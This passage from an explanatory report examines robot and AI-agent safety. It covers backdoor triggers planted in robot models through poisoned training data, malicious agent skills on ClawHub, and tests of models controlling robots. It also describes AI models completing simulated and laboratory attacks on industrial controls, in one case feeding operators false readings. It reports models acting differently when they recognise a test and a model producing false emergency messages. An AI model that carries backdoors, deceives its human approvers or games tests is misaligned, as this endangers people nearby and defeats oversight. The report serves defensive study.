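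In that study, the attack succeeded if the robot failed at its task. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) instead wanted to make the robot do something specific. In *Goal-Oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, they added demonstrations to the training data in which an ordinary object served as the trigger. When the object was in view, the model carried out the attacker's goal 97% of the time. Without the object, it worked as well as a clean model.

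The second attack is more worrying, even though its rate is slightly lower, because the attacker only had to contribute training data, and robot developers often share recordings to save the cost of making their own. Both groups got their main results in simulation, so the percentages may not hold for a real arm in a badly lit warehouse.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal such a trigger. If it appears in a fraction *p* of test scenes, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* scenes is

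1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a trigger object appears in one scene in 10,000, a buyer who runs 1,000 tests has about a 9.5% chance of encountering it. The attacker knows what the object is and can carry it into the room. Further training on the buyer's own tasks may not remove the trigger's effect, since the trigger in *BadVLA* still worked after such training.

### Malicious skills for agents

Agents also depend on add-ons, which are called skills in OpenClaw, the framework used in the Imperial College home. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with code, that tells the agent how to do a new task. Users can download skills from a public collection called ClawHub.

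In February 2026, the security company Koi Security checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Many were disguised as useful tools, with instructions to first install another program that stole passwords.

An early version of the Imperial College study *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave a higher count of 1,184 malicious packages, but a later version dropped it. The researchers had not counted the packages themselves. The figure probably came from Antiy, a Chinese security company, whose analysis gives the same total. Neither count shows how many people installed the skills.

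Most of these skills were designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency, not to control physical devices. But the early version of the Imperial paper includes among its possible attackers a skill that installs its own program for sending messages to the home's broker. The researchers didn't test this attack because they excluded supply-chain attacks. It would probably have worked, because their broker accepted every forged message they sent, and the skill would be running on a machine already inside the encrypted tunnel.

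Malware scanners are built to examine code, but a skill may cause harm through instructions in plain English. An instruction for the agent to download a helper program from a website contains no malicious code, and even a careful reader could mistake it for a normal installation step.

### What each remedy can detect

| Remedy | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Component list | Parts with known flaws | Parts the supplier leaves out |
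| Signed model or add-on | Changes made after signing | Malware or triggers already present |
| Independent firmware inspection | Hidden programs and unexpected connections | Code that arrives later or hides from testers |
| Network isolation and monitoring | Contact with unexpected servers or devices | Misuse that resembles normal traffic |

A software bill of materials lists every piece of software in a product, along with its version. When researchers find a flaw in a common part, an owner with such a list can tell within minutes which devices contain that part. A similar list for an AI model would name the base model, the training data and any later changes. These lists work well against honest mistakes but not against deliberate backdoors, because a company like Videostrong would leave its own backdoor off the list.

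Contracts and assurances can also be unreliable further down the supply chain. Oxylabs, a Lithuanian proxy company, developed one of the programs that XCPE installed. It told KrebsOnSecurity that the supplier had signed a contract and given assurances that users had consented, and that Oxylabs staff had seen the consent screen. The developer had then faked the signals meant to show consent.

A signature on a model or a skill works like the signature on an update, so it stays valid even if the training data contained a trigger. Signing makes authors accountable, because a collection like ClawHub can remove everything signed with the same key once one skill proves malicious. This only deters authors who can't open a new account under another name.

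Inspection has worked best in these cases. HUMAN's researchers found a list of infected apps on the criminals' server, bought the matching devices and watched one install the malware in a laboratory. But an inspector has to buy units from shops, because a dishonest maker can send a clean sample and, as HUMAN notes, not every unit of a listed model is infected. The inspector also has to leave the device running, preferably for weeks, to catch code that loads late, as XCPE's did. Even then the inspector may miss the malware, because one of XCPE's programs could detect a test environment.

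Isolating a device doesn't require anyone to recognise the malware on it. An owner can put a TV box on a guest network, where it can reach the internet but not the lock, the boiler or the agent's computer. This would have stopped Kimwolf from spreading through the home, though criminals could still have rented out the owner's internet connection.

A stricter network lets each device contact only a list of servers it needs. This is practical for a thermostat, which needs very few, but not for a streaming box, which contacts far too many. The owner of a G1 could block its outside connections but would lose automatic updates. Blocking known bad addresses is an even weaker defense, because XCPE kept most of its extra programs on GitHub, a website that millions of programmers use for legitimate work.

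None of these remedies can reliably find a trigger inside a model. For a robot, a separate limit on speed and force is better protection.

### Restricting suppliers by country

Some governments have decided to go beyond inspecting products. In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whose approval a radio device needs before sale, stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones and their critical parts. Models it had already approved could stay on the market. Three months earlier, the US Commerce Department had opened an investigation into whether imported robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. Such investigations can lead to tariffs.

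The best argument for such restrictions is that an inspection covers only the software on a device when it is inspected. The maker can later replace that software with an update, as Vermeer and colleagues warned, and a government can order the maker to do so. Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. A buyer cannot test for an order that has not been given yet, so the maker's location may be the only evidence available in advance.

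Supporters can also cite BADBOX 2.0, since HUMAN traced all the infected devices to factories in mainland China, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Most cheap electronics are made in China, so most infected ones would be too, even if Chinese factories were no worse than others. A fair comparison would need the infection rate among similar devices made elsewhere, which the investigations did not measure.

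Some suppliers in these cases were not Chinese. SharkNinja is American, and HUMAN tied one of the advertising frauds in BADBOX 2.0 to a brand run by a Malaysian company. In July 2026 the FBI seized hundreds of domains belonging to NetNut, a proxy service that used more than 2 million devices, according to Jacobs, in *The FBI and Google just took down a botnet*. NetNut's operator, a publicly traded Israeli company, promised to cooperate with the investigation. Poisoned models and malicious skills do not pass through customs, and anyone can upload them from anywhere.

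The American drone rule also fits the threat poorly. It covers every foreign country, so a drone from a close ally faces the same restriction as one from China. A drone made in the United States can qualify even if its update security is weak. The rule does nothing about foreign drones already in use. It also raises costs for buyers, because Chinese companies sell many of the cheapest drones and robots, including those that universities and security researchers can afford.

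Restricting devices by country makes sense where a single hostile update could do damage that no local safeguard would contain, as with drones over a military base or heavy robots in a port. For thermostats and vacuums, it would be better to require all makers, including SharkNinja in the US and Unitree in China, to ensure that their devices work without company servers and to let outsiders inspect the firmware.

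Google's ban on Videostrong is a third kind of restriction, based on what one supplier did. It is the fairest of the three but also the slowest, because Google found the malware in products made over several years and acted only after more than a million boxes were in people's homes.

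## Tests of language models that control robots

A robot can drive off the top of a staircase even if its firmware is clean, its maker is honest and no attacker is nearby. Several groups have tested for ordinary failures like this by letting language models control robots. Some tests measure whether the model can do the job. Others measure whether it recognises danger, or whether it behaves safely when its commands move real hardware. A good score on one kind of test is weak evidence of how the model would do on the others.

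### Project Fetch: programming a robot dog

In August 2025 Anthropic randomly split eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and gave each team a robot dog. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes how the teams tried to make the dogs fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with their own programs and finally with no human steering. Only one team could use Claude. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long.

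Claude helped most with connecting to the robot's camera and lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. The team without Claude rejected the easiest way to connect because of misleading information online, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. With only two teams, one skilled member could account for much of the difference. All eight people also used Claude every day at work, so the team without it had to work without a familiar tool.

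The experiment also produced a near miss. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at 1 metre per second for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than 5 metres away. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything. Anthropic reasonably attributes this to a human arithmetic error, but a program that compared the commanded distance with the free space ahead would have caught it.

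In the *Project Fetch* follow-up, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same work to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 had been unable to connect to the robot by itself. Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over the four tasks that both human teams had finished, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. It got the robot into position behind the ball but couldn't control the nudges well enough to bring the ball back.

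Both experiments measured competence. In the second, a researcher approved Claude's commands, so the experiment doesn't show what the robot would have done unsupervised. Ilie and colleagues don't report how many commands the researcher rejected, which would have been useful evidence about safety.

### Butter-Bench: a delivery robot in an office

Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs tested six models on a small wheeled robot in *Butter-Bench* (2025). The model chose actions such as driving forward, taking a photo or going to a point on a map, and ordinary software carried them out. Each model had five attempts at each task. Three people did the same tasks with the same tools, without having seen the building's layout.

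| Task | Best score by any model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has left their desk | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short steps | 60% | 100% |
| Complete a whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

The best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, and the people averaged 95%. A Gemini model with extra training for robots did worse, at 27%. All six models date from 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

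Butter-Bench also measures competence, and its scoring sometimes conflicts with safety. Claude Opus 4.1 suspected the right bag but got lost while moving closer to check, and gave up. The benchmark counted this as a failure, the same as a confident wrong answer, although Sharrock and colleagues acknowledge that giving no answer is often better than being overconfident. Claude also achieved the 60% score for route planning, which they attribute to luck.

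The most useful safety findings came from outside the scored tasks. The model tried to drive its robot down stairs until the researchers told it that the robot had wheels. It then began to avoid stairs, but often couldn't tell them from ramps. In one case it recognised the danger and drove closer to photograph the stairs as a warning, but it couldn't control the robot precisely enough and the robot went over the edge.

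### ASIMOV: recognising danger

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests how well models judge physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes its second version, which has 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 pictures with rules about what a robot can handle. The researchers based the scenarios and videos on reports from US hospital emergency departments. In one example, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, judge its severity and predict whether a proposed action would help.

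| What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likely injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct, average of three leading models |
| Judge whether the risk is severe | 88.7% correct, average of the same three |
| Predict how an action would change the risk | 74% correct for top models |
| Judge how severe the risk is after the action | 66% correct for top models |
| Find the last moment to intervene in a video, to within half a second | 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
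| Point only to objects that the robot can safely handle | Broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The models did much better at naming a danger in text than at predicting the effects of an action. The last test gave the model rules such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm, and even the best model often pointed to an object that broke these rules. Therefore, telling a model about its body, as Andon Labs did with the wheels, helps but isn't enough. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally scored lower.

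No robot moved in Jindal and colleagues' tests, so they measured only whether models recognise danger. The newest edition, ASIMOV-Agentic, is closer to a test of behaviour. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it tests whether a model that directs a robot refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person when it is unsure.

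Google released a new planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. This is the right behaviour to test, but the result is Google's claim about its own product. In another test, the model had to find the moment in a video when something happened, and it was off by an average of 0.96 seconds. A robot walking at 1 metre per second would travel almost another metre if it stopped that late.

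*ARC* (2026), which proposes its own system for governing robots, argues that ASIMOV-Agentic checks a model under test conditions but doesn't certify a complete robot or determine what that robot may do at a particular site. That is correct, because whether a robot stops in time also depends on its weight, its brakes and the floor.

### Safe behaviour on a real arm

The study of dangerous requests by Sun and colleagues, described earlier, came closest to measuring safe behaviour on real hardware. Its transcripts also show why testing whether a model recognises a hazard is a poor substitute for testing how it behaves. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on two cleaning products that are dangerous to mix in 21 of 22 trials, and tried to pour them together in 18 of those 21. In 174 trials, models complied with a request to put a can of compressed air on a burner without mentioning pressure, explosion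 or fire. The same models named these hazards when asked about them in text.

A robot that completes its tasks may still be unsafe. For example, it can put every plate in the cupboard but swing its arm too close to someone's head. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites simulations in which systems that completed more than 90% of their tasks behaved unsafely in 18% to 28% of runs. In another set of simulations, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule.

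*Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running such tests on real robots. Before the robot takes each action, separate code called a guard can reduce the action to a safe value, or reject it and end the trial. One common guard limits how far the robot can move in a single action, and could have stopped the robot dog before it reached the table. Guards are needed because unsafe actions can damage the robot. The paper reports that such damage forced another group to stop testing a robot controlled by GPT-6 Astra.

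If a guard stops a dangerous movement during a test, the model and guard together were safe in that trial, but the model still made a dangerous choice. Testers should report both results, because a buyer may use the model with a different guard or with none.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an agent has the same probability *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves reasonably possible, statisticians usually look for the *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

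(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The table uses the exact formula because the shortcut gives too high a bound for very short runs.

| Trials with no failure | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
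| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, since even a perfect agent would get the same bound after the same number of trials. But a short test can rule out very little. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the packages in all five of its Butter-Bench attempts, yet its failure rate could still be as high as 45%. Ilie and colleagues call Claude "quite reliable" on the tasks it can do, after three trials of each. Its consistency across several tasks partly supports this, but an agent that fails more than half the time could still succeed three times in a row on any one task.

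For a household agent that issues 50 commands a day, the bound of 3% after 100 passed trials would still allow 1.5 failures a day. The bound of 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 passed trials would allow a failure every 20 days, or about 18 a year.

An owner might want no more than one failure a year on average. The agent issues 18,250 commands a year, so showing that it meets this standard takes about 55,000 commands without a failure, or three years of use in one home. A single failure during that time would extend the test to nearly five years.

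Serious actions can take even longer to test because they are often rare. If one of the 50 daily commands goes to the front door lock, collecting 3,000 lock commands in one home takes more than eight years. Counting lamp commands too would increase the total but provide very little information about the lock.

In laboratory tests by Leet and colleagues, each new model took 3 to 8 hours to test. If that covered the 80 trials in one of their two benchmarks, 3,000 trials would take roughly 110 to 300 hours. A large company could run that many trials, but the benchmark has only four scenes. Running each scene hundreds of times would give a precise failure rate for those four scenes but little evidence about other settings, such as a kitchen with a dog in it.

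### Attackers, updates and new homes

The calculation is valid only if the trials resemble later use, and an attacker who chooses the agent's inputs can make later use different. A planted instruction, like a hidden trigger in a robot model, may never appear in 3,000 ordinary trials but make the agent fail whenever an attacker uses it.

A model update breaks the assumption that *p* stays the same. On four manipulation tasks, Leet and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 24 percentage points higher than Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra scored 33 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. A more capable model can also fail in new ways. Claude Opus 4.1 could not have driven the robot dog into a table by itself, because it couldn't connect to the robot. Trials of an old model are at best weak evidence about its replacement, so a maker should keep the old version running until the new one has passed its own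 tests.

A new home can contain things that never appeared in the trials. In the first Project Fetch, the team with Claude trained its software to find a green ball. The software worked in testing, but the robot had trouble when the ball was on green artificial grass. Similarly, an agent might run a robot safely for three years in a flat and then drive it down the stairs soon after moving to a house.

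Testing in different homes also makes the trials more independent. If an agent has recorded the back door under the wrong name, it will make the same mistake each time someone asks for that door. A thousand commands in one home therefore provide weaker evidence than ten commands in each of a hundred homes.

### Simulation, supervised trials and staged release

| Method | What it is good for | What it leaves untested |
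|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of runs, including dangerous ones | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Supervised trials | Real objects, sensors and motors | Rare failures, and behaviour with nobody watching |
| Staged release | Ordinary homes and large numbers of commands | Later updates, homes unlike the first ones and attackers who haven't yet taken an interest |

Simulation works best for comparing models and finding obvious faults. The chip maker NVIDIA reports that its simulated benchmark ranks robot-control models in much the same order as a benchmark on real robots. A buyer can use such a ranking to choose a model, but it doesn't show how often the best model will hurt someone. Simulated tests can also fail to reveal a model's caution, not just its dangerous behavior. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to put a screwdriver into a toaster. When the model controlled the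 joints of a real arm, it refused in half the trials because it couldn't check that the toaster was unplugged and cool. No model with direct control of the simulated arm gave that reason.

Supervised trials on real hardware sometimes reveal problems that nobody planned to test. While Andon Labs was developing Butter-Bench, a charging dock broke as the robot's battery was running out. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was controlling the robot, responded with pages of false emergency messages and song lyrics. The researchers couldn't reproduce this with newer models.

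A supervisor who stops a robot prevents an injury but also loses the chance to see whether the robot would have stopped by itself, so testers should count every intervention as a failure. If Anthropic had counted only collisions, it would have recorded no failure when the robot dog ran towards the table. Models may also be more careful when they recognise a test, so Sun and colleagues warn that the refusal rates they measured may be too high.

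In a staged release, a maker starts with a few homes or a few permitted actions and expands as evidence builds up. Google took a limited step in this direction with its July models, opening the planning model to developers but giving the models that produce movements only to early-access partners. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) also forbids using the planning model for safety-critical work, including work in areas where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Read literally, that excludes most work by a heavy robot near people. The limit is sensible given the evidence so far, but it relies on customers to follow it.

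Of these methods, only staged release can produce enough ordinary use to measure very rare failures. To show that dangerous failures happen no more than once per home in 100 years, a maker with robots in 1,000 homes needs about 110 days without a dangerous failure in any of them. Even at that rate, a million homes could have 10,000 dangerous failures a year. A maker that can't accept that number needs independent protective equipment that limits the harm when the agent fails, because testing to a much lower rate would take too long.

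The count also depends on somebody noticing each failure. If a lock has no sensor on its bolt, the maker's records may show a success when the door is still unlocked. Homes in the first stage should therefore have more sensors than the final product needs.

Staged release also puts residents and their guests at risk during the test, including guests who never agreed to it. A maker should therefore begin with lamps, then add a boiler that has its own cut-out, and leave the front-door lock until later. Even if the agent has handled the lamps well, the lock will still need its own supervised trials and small first stage.

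## AI in industrial plants: the joint government guidance of December 2025

No practical test can show that an agent will cause an accident only once in a thousand years. Industrial plants that need such low rates have long relied on separate protective equipment that still works when the main controls go wrong. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025), which advises operators who want to add AI to such plants. CISA and Australia's cyber security centre led the work, with help from the oil company BP and several security firms. The advice is voluntary, unlike the European product laws that machine makers must satisfy before sale.

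### The four principles

1. Understand AI. Operators should learn its particular risks, check that the developer built it securely, and train their staff.
2. Consider whether AI suits the job. An established tool may do it with less risk.
3. Set up governance and assurance. Operators should decide who is responsible for the AI, and test it away from the working plant first.
4. Build in oversight and failsafe practices. Operators should monitor the AI and plan for its failure.

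Much of the guidance is ordinary good practice, but some details are more useful. The agencies want operators to list every AI component in the plant and log its decisions under an identity that no person or other machine shares. They also want suppliers to disclose any AI in their equipment and let the operator switch it off. A good inventory would show operators whether their AI can send commands to the plant, which many respondents to the SANS survey didn't know.

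### Language models and safety decisions

The agencies' strongest warning is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant, mainly because a model can invent a plausible but false answer. For example, an operator who asks whether it is safe to restart a pump might get a confident "yes" based on an invented sensor reading. The agencies also warn that AI systems may respond too slowly for industrial control, become less accurate as the plant changes, and fall short of existing safety certifications.

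The guidance leaves room for some AI in safety work. Its list of possible uses includes small predictive models that run on local controllers and help keep equipment in a known safe state. Engineers can test a model with six sensor inputs far more thoroughly than a language model that accepts any sentence. But a plant's records contain very few emergencies to train the smaller model on, and the agencies acknowledge that such rare cases are hard to capture.

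### Data flows, human approval and manual control

The agencies prefer a "push-based" design, in which the plant sends data to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back into the plant. For example, a pump might send its vibration readings to an outside server, where a model predicts when a bearing will fail. A maintenance planner then decides what to do. An attacker who took over the model could give the planner bad advice but couldn't use that link to reach the pump.

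A one-way flow rules out an agent that sends commands itself. The agencies don't forbid such agents, but they advise operators to limit active control without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. A safety threshold or a reading from a second sensor should bring in a person if an AI system changes the control logic.

The agencies also want the plant to return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI's performance falls below a set level. That requires people who can still run the plant by hand, and the agencies warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skill. Operators should therefore practise running the plant without AI before an emergency requires it.

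### A safety function that the agent can't reach

The guidance assumes that plants have safety functions and explains little about how they work. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), which writes standards for electrical equipment, defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs.

Suppose an agent adjusts the burner of a factory's steam boiler to keep the pressure at 10 bar. A separate safety controller, with its own pressure sensor and wiring, closes the fuel valve if the pressure reaches 12 bar. The agent can read the pressure and see that the valve has closed, but it has no connection that would let it command or reprogram the safety controller.

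Like the cut-out on a household boiler, the safety controller acts regardless of what caused the problem. But it protects only against hazards that someone foresaw and that a sensor can measure. If the agent adds the wrong ingredient to a medicine, the pressure stays normal, so the controller leaves the valve open.

### Integrity levels, with an example

Engineers grade such functions by safety integrity level. The low-demand figures are valid only if the function has to act (a "demand") no more than once a year. For functions that act more often, engineers count dangerous failures per hour, and Drives and Controls' *IEC 62061* lists those rates for machinery.

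| Level | Low demand: fails on | High demand: one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 demands | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 demands | 10 million to 100 million hours |

The numbers describe random hardware failures, such as a sticking valve. IEC explains that safety integrity also covers systematic failures, including software faults. Engineers can't use wear to calculate the chance of a bug, so the standards also require strict methods of design and review.

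For the boiler, the calculation is short:

hazardous events per year = dangerous requests per year × probability that the safety function fails

If the agent makes one dangerous request a year and the safety function fails with a probability of 0.001, the boiler will have one hazardous event every 1,000 years on average. Without the safety function, the agent would cause one every year. The agent can therefore be much less reliable than the plant as a whole needs to be.

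If the agent makes a dangerous request every week, the function no longer operates in low-demand mode. It would therefore be wrong to multiply 52 by 0.001 and expect 0.052 events a year, or one in about 19 years.

To see why, suppose the valve sticks open once in 500 years on average and engineers test it every January. A valve that sticks during the year stays stuck for about six months before the test reveals it, so the chance of finding it stuck at a random moment is 1/500 × 1/2, or 0.001. With one request a year, the January test often finds the fault before a request arrives, but with weekly requests, the next one comes within days of the fault and causes an accident. Accidents then happen about as often as the valve sticks, or 0.002 times a year.

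The multiplication exaggerated the danger 26-fold because it counted every request during a single fault as a new accident. The corrected figure could still be too low, since a valve that slams shut every week may wear out sooner. An agent like this would also shut the boiler down 52 times a year, and a manager tired of the interruptions might raise the limit. Withdrawing the agent would be wiser.

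The calculation no longer holds if the agent can change the limit. Suppose a misled agent raises it from 12 bar to 20 and then turns up the burner. The sensor and valve work as designed, but they act after the boiler has burst. The formula is valid only if the dangerous request and the failed protection have separate causes, and here one agent caused both. The probability that the protection fails is then close to 1, so the plant is back to about one hazardous event a year.

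The safety function can also lose its independence from the agent in less visible ways. An agent that can put the safety function into maintenance mode can bypass the limit without changing it. If the agent and the safety controller share a sensor that reads too low, the agent adds heat while the controller detects nothing wrong. One good protection is a key switch on the safety controller that somebody has to turn by hand before its settings can change.

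### Speed limits and emergency stops on robots

A robot arm can be set up the same way. The agent chooses the movements, while a separate safety controller measures speed and force and stops the arm if either is too high. Under Universal Robots' rule on safety parameters, an agent would invalidate the arm's safety approval each time it changed one.

A speed limit has to work whenever the arm moves, so engineers use the hourly rates. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), the standard for machine control systems, is written mainly for functions in high or continuous demand. At level 2, an arm that ran day and night would have one dangerous failure roughly every 114 to 1,140 years. A company with 1,000 such arms should expect one to nine such failures a year. Most would injure nobody, because an injury also requires the arm to move too fast while a person is in its way.

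A hard-wired emergency stop is a button that cuts power to the motors through a circuit that doesn't pass through the main computer. On a typical robot arm, brakes then hold the joints in place. The button helps only if someone sees the danger and reaches it in time, so it can't replace the speed limit.

### What survives a compromised controller

CVE-2026-8153, the flaw in Universal Robots' controller software described at the start, is a good test case for these protections. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty discovered it. Universal Robots' advisory of 11 May, *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. According to CISA's assessment, reproduced in GCVE (2026), attackers could automate the attack and gain total control of the affected software.

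Version 5.25.1 of the software fixes the vulnerability. Owners who can't install it yet should switch off the vulnerable service, or at least allow only trusted computers to connect, and keep the robot behind a firewall.

The advisory doesn't state whether the speed limits, force limits and emergency stop would keep working after an attack. That matters more to someone standing beside the arm than the score of 9.8 does. The score measures effects on data and software, so an arm in a locked cage gets the same score as one that hands parts to a worker. Unless the maker answers the question, an owner has to check where each protection runs.

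| Protection | If an intruder controls the main computer |
|---|---|
| Speed limit written into the robot's program | Fails |
| Approval request on the controller's screen | Fails, because the intruder can hide it or approve it |
| Speed and force limits in a separate safety controller | Hold if the main computer can't change them |
| Emergency stop that sends a message to the main computer | Can fail |
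| Emergency stop wired to the motor power | Holds |

A password on the safety settings adds little protection if the main computer checks the password. Makers could test the arm's limits in a laboratory by having an engineer with full control of the main computer try to exceed them. Makers should publish the result, and buyers who plan to connect an agent should ask for it.

### AI models that attack simulated controls

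AI also helps attackers get into a plant faster. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures this with Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial controls. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the attack as seven steps long.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the result showed little about its skill with industrial equipment, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed at the same stage. By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first success by any model, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI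 cyber capability advancing?*

The simulation was easier than a real attack would be. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The three successes show that a model can complete such an attack without help, but not how it would do against a well-defended plant.

AISI's later test of a hardened network makes the IT barrier look less dependable. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated research company in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The network had no industrial controls or human defenders, and a router mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But the IT steps had stopped the earlier models in Cooling Tower, so the result still matters for plants whose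 main protection is their office firewall.

The consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models on real industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory in Virginia. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models met all eight attack objectives. In one run they got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes, and in another test they took control of a robot arm and moved it. People had to approve any physical action. Booz Allen sells security services, and outsiders can't easily repeat the test because the company has not named the two models.

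Its results partly support separation. In one run, a local control setting prevented a remote motor start, much as a key switch would. But the models often found another route when blocked. One model also identified a possible way to take control of a protective relay, which cuts the power after an electrical fault. Such a device is not fully independent if it shares a network with everything else.

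The test also showed a weakness in human approval. The models gained the ability to command controllers while showing operators false information, and an operator who relies on that information to approve an action provides no protection. The agencies advise checking AI output against other sensors, or against what staff can see and hear themselves. That check would help here too, provided the other sensors' readings don't reach staff through the same screen.

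InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the model mapped the robot arm's protective zones and movement limits before making a controlled movement. Neither account describes an attempt to exceed those limits, so the test doesn't resolve the question raised by the Universal Robots flaw.

Attackers already use such tools outside laboratories. On 30 November 2026 CISA warned that it had responded to numerous incidents involving AI attack software, some at critical infrastructure organisations, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA found that the tools made attackers faster but gave them no new methods. In the six months before the Booz Allen report, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and caused flooding, though Help Net Security notes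 that nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI.

### What separation costs the operator

Operators have good reasons to want AI, which the agencies expect to improve efficiency, cut costs and support better decisions. Their fictional example is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of cutting downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%.

A one-way data flow has almost no drawbacks for work like that, because a planner with 30 days' notice has time to read the recommendation and arrange the repair. But it is a serious limitation if the agent is supposed to adjust a furnace every minute as electricity prices change, because a person cannot approve adjustments that often.

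In that case an operator could reasonably give up the one-way flow and let the agent propose settings through a narrow connection, with the automatic checks that Michael Hoffman recommended in the SANS report. This is riskier than the agencies' preferred design because it gives an attacker a path into the plant. It is defensible only if a separate safety function protects against the worst thing the agent could do with the permitted settings.

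A separate safety function requires the plant to buy and test a second sensor, controller and valve, and a false alarm can stop production for hours. A fixed limit may also be too strict. If a reactor can safely run hotter with one recipe than with another, a single limit has to be set for the recipe that needs the lower temperature, and the plant loses output whenever it uses the other.

Letting the agent choose the limit would recover that output but remove the protection. Engineers can instead approve one limit for each recipe in advance and have a person select it with a key switch. The agent can still be useful below the limit, for example by holding the temperature steadier than a tired operator would.

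Some operators may also argue that an AI system could recognise an emergency before any fixed limit is reached. They can use that ability without giving the agent power over the safety function, by letting it request an early shutdown through the ordinary controls but not prevent or cancel one that the safety controller has started. An attacker could abuse these requests to stop production, so the arrangement suits a boiler that cools down harmlessly better than a process that becomes dangerous when it stops halfway.

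## European product law: what must be shown before sale

The guidance for industrial plants is voluntary, but a company that sells a robot in the European Union must meet binding rules. Such a company might sell a 40 kg home robot with two arms that loads the dishwasher, carries laundry and fetches medicine. A language model running on another company's cloud service plans the robot's work by choosing from a list of skills.

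No authority approves such a robot before it goes on sale. The maker carries out a conformity assessment to show that the product meets the legal requirements, then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. For some products, an independent testing organisation called a notified body must take part.

Three EU laws matter most for this robot, and they start at different times.

| Date | What begins |
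|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report exploited flaws and severe security incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006 |
| 11 December 2027 | Remaining duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, and matching rules in machinery law |

The main dates for the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act do not appear to have changed. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 law, amended the Machinery Regulation but not its start date (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). For the Cyber Resilience Act, *Get Ready* (September 2026), from the law firm Skadden, still gave 11 December 2027, and NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gave the same month.

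A robot that reaches the EU market in December 2026 has to meet only the old machinery directive, and shops can keep selling that unit after January 2027.

### Whether a home robot counts as machinery

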